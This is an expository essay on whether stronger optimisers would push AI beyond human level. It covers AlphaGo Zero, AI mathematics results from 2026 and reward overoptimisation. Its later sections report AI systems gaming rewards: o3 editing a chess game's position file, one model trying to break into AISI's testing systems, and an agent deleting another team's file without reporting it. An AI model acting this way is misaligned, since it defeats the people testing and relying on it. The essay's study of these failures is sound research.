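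3. Human level is therefore no natural ceiling.
4. A better search would find much better systems than gradient descent has found.
5. A better search would therefore take machines far beyond human level.

A single program that beats every human at Go is enough to prove that the best humans had not reached the limit of the game. It doesn't follow that the best people can also be surpassed at other tasks, such as proving theorems or running a company, though that is a reasonable bet.

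The larger assumption is that a better search would find much better systems. If so, the conclusion follows for any task on which gradient descent has already reached human level. But the crudeness of gradient descent doesn't show that better systems exist, because a crude search sometimes finds the best answer. On the two-valley curve, gradient descent finds the global minimum if it starts at $w = 0$. In the one-parameter network, it converges to $w = 3$, and Newton's method converges to the same value faster.

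The success of a crude search may mean that there is a lot of room above human level, or just that the task is easy. A crude search can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, and a better one could not improve on that.

Go provides direct evidence that a better search can be far more capable, if "a better search" means more look-ahead guided by a good network. AlphaGo Zero's network played at about professional level by itself, and adding tree search raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. This does not show that a better way of training the network would have helped as much.

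### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The best-known attempt to draw a general lesson from AlphaGo Zero is Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had debated "foom", the idea that a single AI system might rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, while Yudkowsky thought a good general design would matter more.

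AlphaGo Zero looked like evidence for design. It had one network and learned without hand-made features or human games. It used none of the knowledge people had built up over centuries, including joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, and played better without it. One laboratory built it without needing components from a wider market. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any professional, although no program had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

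Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, yet this had brought them nowhere near the breadth of human ability. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. He thought the best way to judge whether broad ability requires complexity was to look at the complexity of systems that have it, such as the human brain. He conceded that neither position was easy to refute.

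Yudkowsky has a good answer to the objection that Go is a special case. People played the same closed game, with the same rules and exact score, and still took centuries to reach a level that AlphaGo Zero passed in three days. But AlphaGo Zero also had far more practice than any one person. Its first run used 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It learned less from each game than people do, and surpassed them because it could play so many games so quickly.

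Hanson's strongest point is that excellence at one task is little evidence of breadth. His comparison is weak, though, because a sorting program only sorts, whereas gradient descent has trained networks for photographs, board games, video games and text. One reader who leaned towards Hanson wrote that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind. Language models have since come close to providing one. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of Yudkowsky's essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models. They used a standard transformer and a great deal of computation, and they beat specialised programs without being trained for those programs' tasks. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same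 design.

Yudkowsky (2016) had made a related argument in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written while AlphaGo was still playing Lee Sedol. He described human-level skill as a small part of the range of possible skill, which an improving program will cross quickly. AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee in five months.

Lee then won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the period in which programs are superhuman but still have flaws people can exploit might be longer than he had thought. In Go it lasted years, since people could still beat KataGo with the cyclic attack more than six years after the match.

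In the same essay, Yudkowsky also argues that there should be more room to surpass humans outside Go than in it, because Go is simple and people know all its rules. He imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house and has enough computing power to consider every possible design. The search finds the plans for an air conditioner, but the searcher throws them away because nobody in the eleventh century knows enough physics to see why the machine would work. The example is meant to show how far solutions can lie beyond people's understanding, but it also shows a limit on what a better search can do by itself, since this one found the answer and failed only because the searcher couldn't judge it.

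### What made Go easy to learn

Four features made Go unusually easy for a program to learn, one of which is that the program can always find out who won. Image recognition lacks most of these features. Mathematics has more of them than one might expect, if the proofs are in a form that a computer can check.

| | Go | Photographs | Formal mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Short and complete | No rule defines a dog | Rules of logic |
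| Practice | Unlimited self-play | Needs new pictures and labels | Programs can write and check attempts |
| Information | The whole position | One view, often partly blocked | Everything is in the statement and axioms |
| Score | Exact | Human labels, some of them wrong | The checker accepts or rejects |

The fast simulator probably mattered most. If each game had taken an hour on a real board, 4.9 million games played one after another would have lasted about 560 years.

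Knowing the rules in advance seems less essential. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, looked ahead using a model of the game it had learned itself, and did slightly better than AlphaZero at Go. It still trained on huge numbers of real games with exact results. Programs can also cope with hidden information, though with more difficulty. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players at StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map. But it began by imitating human games and did not surpass the very best players.

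Self-play had a further advantage, which was that the opponent was always equally good. A program that learns from its results needs some successes and some failures to compare. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the variance of its scores is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is a half. In self-play it stays near that value from the first random games to the last superhuman ones. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every time, and the results would contain nothing to learn from. Hard theorems present the same difficulty. A checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense, so a program that succeeds once in a million attempts gets almost no guidance.

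Image recognition had no simulator and no exact score, so people labelled pictures instead. A label choosing one of 1,000 categories carries up to about 10 bits of information, while the result of a game carries at most one. ImageNet's 1.2 million training labels held up to about 12 million bits, more than the results of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. AlphaGo Zero also learned from the moves its search preferred, which gave it much more information than the results alone. Labels also cost money, and a program can't make more of them by practising.

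A network can learn from human labels and still beat humans if the labellers' mistakes are random. Suppose they call a husky a malamute one time in ten. The network with the lowest loss gives "husky" a probability of 0.9, so its top prediction is right every time. But if the labellers always get one kind of husky wrong, the network learns the mistake, and a stronger optimiser learns it more exactly.

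### Ceilings

Some tasks have a limit that no search can pass, such as perfect play in Go. Superhuman Go programs are probably still some way below that limit, but trained programs have reached perfect play on small Hex boards, and further training did not improve them.

Prediction has a limit too, because some things are uncertain however good the model is. If the true probabilities of the possible next words are $p_i$ and a model gives them probabilities $q_i$, its average loss is

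$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so training can reduce only the second. Suppose that writers follow a certain phrase with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.632. The lowest possible loss is 0.611, so even a perfect search could lower the loss by only about 0.02. Small reductions in loss can still matter, since they may come from the few words that require real understanding.

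The clearest example of a ceiling comes from mathematics and dates from November 2026. The method taught in schools for multiplying two tables of numbers, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to the quarters of a large table reduces the total to about $n^{2.81}$, because $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$. Further work had reduced the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The exponent could not be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

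OpenAI's models lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4 (2.25) in a paper of 2 October 2026. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this type of argument could never get below 9/4. Their result left open whether a quite different method could.

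On 24 November OpenAI proved that, for every $n$, any method of multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For $n = 10{,}000$ the minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. The proof supposes that a method could beat this limit and uses it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network of simple operations, until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows. Even a search with unlimited computing power would therefore not find a method that beats the limit.

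So a better search improved on the best human result, but then no further improvement was possible. That limit applies to only one operation, however. Maier points out that the running times of many problems on networks and equations depend on the speed of this multiplication, and that there may be faster ways to solve some of them without it.

A conjectured limit is much weaker evidence. Experts expected faster matrix multiplication than is possible. They made the opposite mistake about 3-SAT, since most accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis until it was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic credits its refutation to an internal Claude model, whose algorithm can count the solutions as well as detect whether any exist. But refuting a supposed limit doesn't always bring new abilities. Szeider showed that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that a computer could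 store.

### The record in 2026

It is no longer plausible that gradient descent does this well only in games, though that was a reasonable suspicion when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AlphaGo Zero. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their full training methods, but large language models with published methods have learned by local gradient steps, and the models that solved these problems very probably did too.

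| Date in 2026 | Result | How the search ran |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| 6 October | 377 results on open problems | Mostly one OpenAI agent and one prompt each |
| 26 and 27 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI and Anthropic models, separately |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | A mathematician worked with Claude for months |
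| 24 November | The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | An OpenAI model |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that it can. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with Claude.

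Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Nobody yet understands the whole argument, but Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several checkers accept it.

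Checking on this scale gives mathematics the reliable score that the eleventh-century searcher lacked. Errors can get through without it, and OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October manuscripts in algebraic geometry, none of them in Lean, after someone found a wrong sign. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that gradient descent can succeed far beyond games, but weaker evidence about work whose quality is hard to check, such as setting a company's strategy. Progress on such work may be slower even with a much better search.

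The record also gives mixed support to both sides of the 2017 debate. A single general design now handles text, images and research mathematics, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But no laboratory has pulled far ahead in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis a day apart. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

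### Scale, data, reinforcement learning and optimisers

The 2026 results test the argument about better search only if better search produced them. Neither company has published an experiment that varies one factor at a time, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much each factor contributed, but the available evidence does suggest which ones mattered.

Computation used while solving made a large difference on the hardest problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the Navier–Stokes agents found their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* (Kanchwala) gives the number of agents as roughly 10,000. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work by a single agent.

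By contrast, most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average as about three hours of thinking by the Pro version of ChatGPT. For these problems, the trained model must have contributed more than the breadth of the search did, though three hours of thinking is itself a long search.

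Human knowledge mattered much more than it had for AlphaGo Zero, because the pretraining text includes a great deal of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's coverage. Alpöge also chose the direction of the work, moving the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof's reliance on earlier mathematics supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, although one model had absorbed that knowledge without the market in specialised parts that he expected.

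The role of data in the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on the problem, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge put into Codex. By his account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer his question about training. The rumours alone may have helped by suggesting that the problem could be solved.

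The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to see in an earlier experiment. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained language model and rewarded it mainly for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its pretraining hadn't changed, so the gain came from reinforcement learning, including the longer chains of reasoning it learned to write. Without pretraining, the method would hardly have worked, because the model would almost never have found a correct answer to learn from.

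Better optimisers have probably contributed least. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes ten years of attempts to replace the Adam optimiser. The mathematician Michael Crawshaw calls these attempts a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Muon, the most serious alternative, came out of a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, and even there Adam handled the input and output layers.

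Andy Jones's Hex results, about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, give a rough idea of how much a better training method might be worth. The best recent optimisers save about as much training as 1.3 times the computation would buy. If that saving counts like extra computation, the gain is

$$500 \times \log_{10} 1.3 \approx 57 \text{ points},$$

enough to win about 58% of games against the same program trained the old way. An optimiser ten times as efficient would win about 95%, and one a thousand times as efficient would gain 1,500 points, unless it reached perfect play first. No published method comes close to even a tenfold saving on a well-tuned AdamW. The progress from Go to the Riemann hypothesis came mostly from giving local gradient methods more computation, more data and better training targets. It therefore refutes the idea that so crude a search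 had to stall at human level, but it leaves the bet on a much better training method almost untested.

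## What happens when more optimisation is applied to an imperfect measure?

A better search finds options that score higher, so how useful it is depends on what the score measures. In Go, the score measures the goal itself, winning under the rules, so a program that wins more games is better at Go, whatever moves it plays. AlphaGo Zero's network could misjudge a position, but every finished game gave it a correct result to learn from. More search and training therefore made the program stronger.

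In most tasks, people cannot score the goal itself and have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Sometimes this is because the goal is hard to define, as with a suitably polite tone, and sometimes because it is easy to recognise but reached too rarely for a system to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Learning agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's points instead. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance and killed monsters for points.

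Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law doesn't specify how much optimisation it takes for this to happen, or how bad the results get afterwards. Researchers have run several experiments to try to find out.

### Images that only a classifier recognises

Gradient ascent can adjust an image as easily as a network. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) kept the weights of a trained AlexNet fixed and changed an image's pixels to raise the network's score for one category. They started from the average of ImageNet's photographs plus a little noise, used backpropagation to find how each pixel affected the score, and repeated the step until the network gave the category a probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognisable to people. This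 differs from fooling a classifier with tiny changes to a photograph, because the search did not start from a picture of any particular object.

The way a classifier calculates probabilities helps explain the result. It gives each category $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With 1,000 categories, $p_i$ reaches 99.99% once $z_i$ is about 16 higher than every other score. An image can meet that condition without looking like a photograph of anything. In training, the network only had to tell photographs of different things apart, so it would also label as "starfish" vast numbers of images that no camera would ever produce.

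Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images with a genetic algorithm. When the algorithm altered individual pixels, the classifier's median probability for the target category was only 22% after 20,000 generations. Evolving small networks that draw regular patterns raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. The patterns often included something typical of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but few people would have guessed the category from the picture. Many patterns repeated one feature, and removing the extra copies often made the classifier slightly less confident.

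A penalty on extreme pixel values made the gradient-ascent images more recognisable and lowered their scores slightly. The highest-scoring images were therefore not the most recognisable.

The team then tried to repair the measure by adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate category. This failed for a network that read handwritten digits. Even after 15 rounds of retraining, evolutionary search could still find unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked much better for the ImageNet network, whose median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

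### Reward models

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models to give answers that people like. They can't ask a person to judge every answer, so they collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Dharna and colleagues report that Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model for too long against a reward model for cheerful text. The language model steered every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. In at least one case it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano's explanation was that the reward model measured cheerfulness poorly and rated weddings as cheerful with more confidence than other happy events.

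Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the "gold" reward. They had a language model write pairs of answers to a wide range of requests, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

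The experiments used two optimisation methods. The first, reinforcement learning, changes the language model's weights. The second, best-of-$n$ sampling, has the unchanged model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To put the amount of optimisation on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimised one gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

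$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the optimised model always gives an answer that the original gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it rises slowly, to 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the divergence and found that two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

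$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Both curves rise at first, then level off and fall. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling (illustrative values, not fitted ones). The gold reward then peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta = 5$.

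| Samples to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress. Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred samples. The true score declines slowly in this example, and nobody would draw 200 billion samples to answer a question. But reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, because each step builds on the last.

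Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same gain, partly because it can change the model's answers in ways that affect neither reward, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their results looked similar when plotted against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

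### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy's score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Picking answers with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

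If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an average gold reward of only 2, but an answer with a proxy score of 6 is still better, averaging 3. With this kind of noise, selecting for higher proxy scores never lowers the average gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers far longer than any in those comparisons, even though the extra length has stopped improving them. Similarly, the classifier had learned from photographs and then had to classify images nothing like them.

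They found no sign that their language models were deliberately manipulating the proxy, and thought the models were too weak to do so. They warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

### Better measures tolerate more optimisation

Larger reward models were more reliable proxies. As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold reward reached a higher peak, and did so after more optimisation. In the illustration, halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would double the maximum gold reward to 2.5 and move the peak to $d = 5$. Choosing among 200 billion samples would then give that maximum, rather than no gain at all as it did with the original $\beta$.

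More human judgements should help too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, and above that they improved as comparisons were added. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality cannot be much more than

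$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. More optimisation raises this limit only until $K$ reaches $\log(pM)$. After that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the threshold by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which at best justifies choosing among about ten times as many samples.

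They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted the results far better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. So extra data makes a measure safer to optimise, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

The language model's size had little effect on how it over-optimised the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a proxy more.

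Developers can also collect fresh human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on the language model's current answers. If they do this $k$ times, and each round behaves like the first, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$.

The curve has a similar shape even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact formula may matter less than the fact that the curve rises and then falls.

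None of these experiments used people as the final judge, and human judgement is also an imperfect measure. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A perfect model of those people's judgements would have rewarded the same trick.

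### Agents that exploit faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward. Their four simulations covered road traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a true reward and at least one faulty version, with nine faulty versions in all. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some tests they instead varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

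With five of the nine faulty rewards, agents with larger networks earned less of the true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, as agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

One of the sudden drops happened where cars join a motorway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks slowed the traffic slightly and let their car merge. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road, so that nobody else had to slow down. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and must slow to 27 to let in one more, which then matches their speed. The average is 27. If the extra car stops instead, the average is

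$$\frac{19 \times 30 + 0}{20} = 28.5,$$

but its passengers never arrive. Average speed and short journeys had gone together for all the strategies that the smaller networks used, so tests on those networks would have given no warning.

The epidemic example is less clear-cut. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the true reward only because it included a political penalty for restricting people before the danger was visible. Someone who gave that penalty less weight might prefer the larger networks' policies.

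Larger networks did no harm with the other four faulty rewards, but longer training did harm with one of them, a version of Riverraid that penalised jerky flying too lightly. The true reward rose at first and then fell. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, and the proxy and the true reward happened to rise together.

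Accounts from other researchers show how hard such loopholes are to foresee. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about agents that fought small battles in StarCraft II and earned reward for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, and the agents learned to damage the shields, let them recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units. Jakob Foerster described another problem in the same project. The agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, and StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought for them. The team saw the rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. Training strengthens whatever behaviour brings more reward, so an agent can learn either trick without having goals of its own.

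A NetHack experiment suggests that better search can uncover loopholes that weaker methods miss. Martin Klissarov and colleagues set agents the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Guided by a language model's judgements of progress, the agents succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. But they did so without leaving the first level. They killed a yellow mould and ate it, which made their character hallucinate. Monsters then appeared as random other creatures, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers thought theirs did because it explored more effectively.

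### Do stronger models cheat more?

Even in chess, the score is a reliable goal only if the player can only make legal moves. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which they could not do fairly, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the position, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in 36% of its runs.

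Later tests do not consistently show stronger models cheating more, although that comparison suggests they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked how often models broke the rules in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI concluded that the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model, as well as on its capability.

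The newest figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which gave 20 models 25 ordinary tasks in which cheating was possible. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available in December 2026, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. In one task, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

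These results contradict the simple rule that stronger models cheat more. They don't show that capability makes models more honest, because the models also differ in their training data, their rewards and the effort their developers put into preventing cheating.

A model may also cheat less often only because it can solve more tasks honestly. Suppose a weak model can't find an honest solution to 40% of tasks and cheats on half of those, so it cheats on 20% of tasks overall. A stronger model can't find an honest solution to 5% of tasks and cheats on 80% of those, or 4% overall. The stronger model cheats a fifth as often, but is more likely to cheat when it is stuck. This might help to reconcile the chess result with Gray Swan's, since the chess game left no realistic way to win honestly.

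The rate also doesn't measure how serious the cheating is. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage, but a weaker model could hardly have attempted this. AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays the same.

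### Separating capability from training

Gao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues varied model size while keeping the reward the same, so they could isolate the effect of size. None of the comparisons of current models does this. A proper test would train several sizes of one model on the same data with the same rewards, then train the series again with one change, such as stricter checks for cheating. Comparing sizes within a series would show the effect of capability, and comparing the two series at the same size would show the effect of the checks. At the scale of the strongest models, probably only their developers could afford this test.

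Each model would also need identical instructions and surroundings, because these can change the result substantially. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had seen no one else's work, 33% of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A gap of that size between two models could therefore come entirely from differences in what the testers showed them.

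The tasks should include some that the models can solve honestly and some that they can't, to separate willingness to cheat from need. Testers could also tell each model to look for a cheat, to check whether a model with a low rate avoids cheating or fails to find a way. Cheats are also hard to count. AISI used another language model to spot them and warns that it may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in programming tasks so that a computer can detect automatically when a model uses one.

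The effects of capability and training may also depend on each other. Stricter checks might stop a small model from cheating but teach a larger one to find cheats that the checks miss. The gap between the two series would then shrink as the models grew, and results from small models would make the checks look more effective than they are on larger ones.

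## Would a much stronger optimiser produce a different kind of system?

Apart from lapses such as cheating, systems trained by gradient descent mostly do what their training rewarded. One explanation is that gradient descent is too weak a search to find anything more dangerous. If so, a stronger search might produce systems that behave very differently, and experience with today's networks would be a poor guide to them.

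Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2018, in an exchange about Paul Christiano's research agenda. Christiano wanted to train AI systems in many small rounds, with people using each model to help them judge the next. Yudkowsky objected that people can assume gradient descent is neutral, but not an optimiser powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thought from human-labelled examples. Christiano asked whether he meant that gradient descent was neutral only because it was weak, or that it was neutral but liable to find a system that was not.

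An optimiser is neutral if only the score affects which option it picks. Gradient descent is neutral in this sense, but so is a perfect search that returns the highest-scoring option, so an optimiser doesn't have to be weak to be neutral. An optimiser that was itself an AI with aims might not be neutral, because it might favour some options for its own reasons. Christiano said he was nearly always talking about gradient descent, though he expected AI systems to take over optimisation in the very long run.

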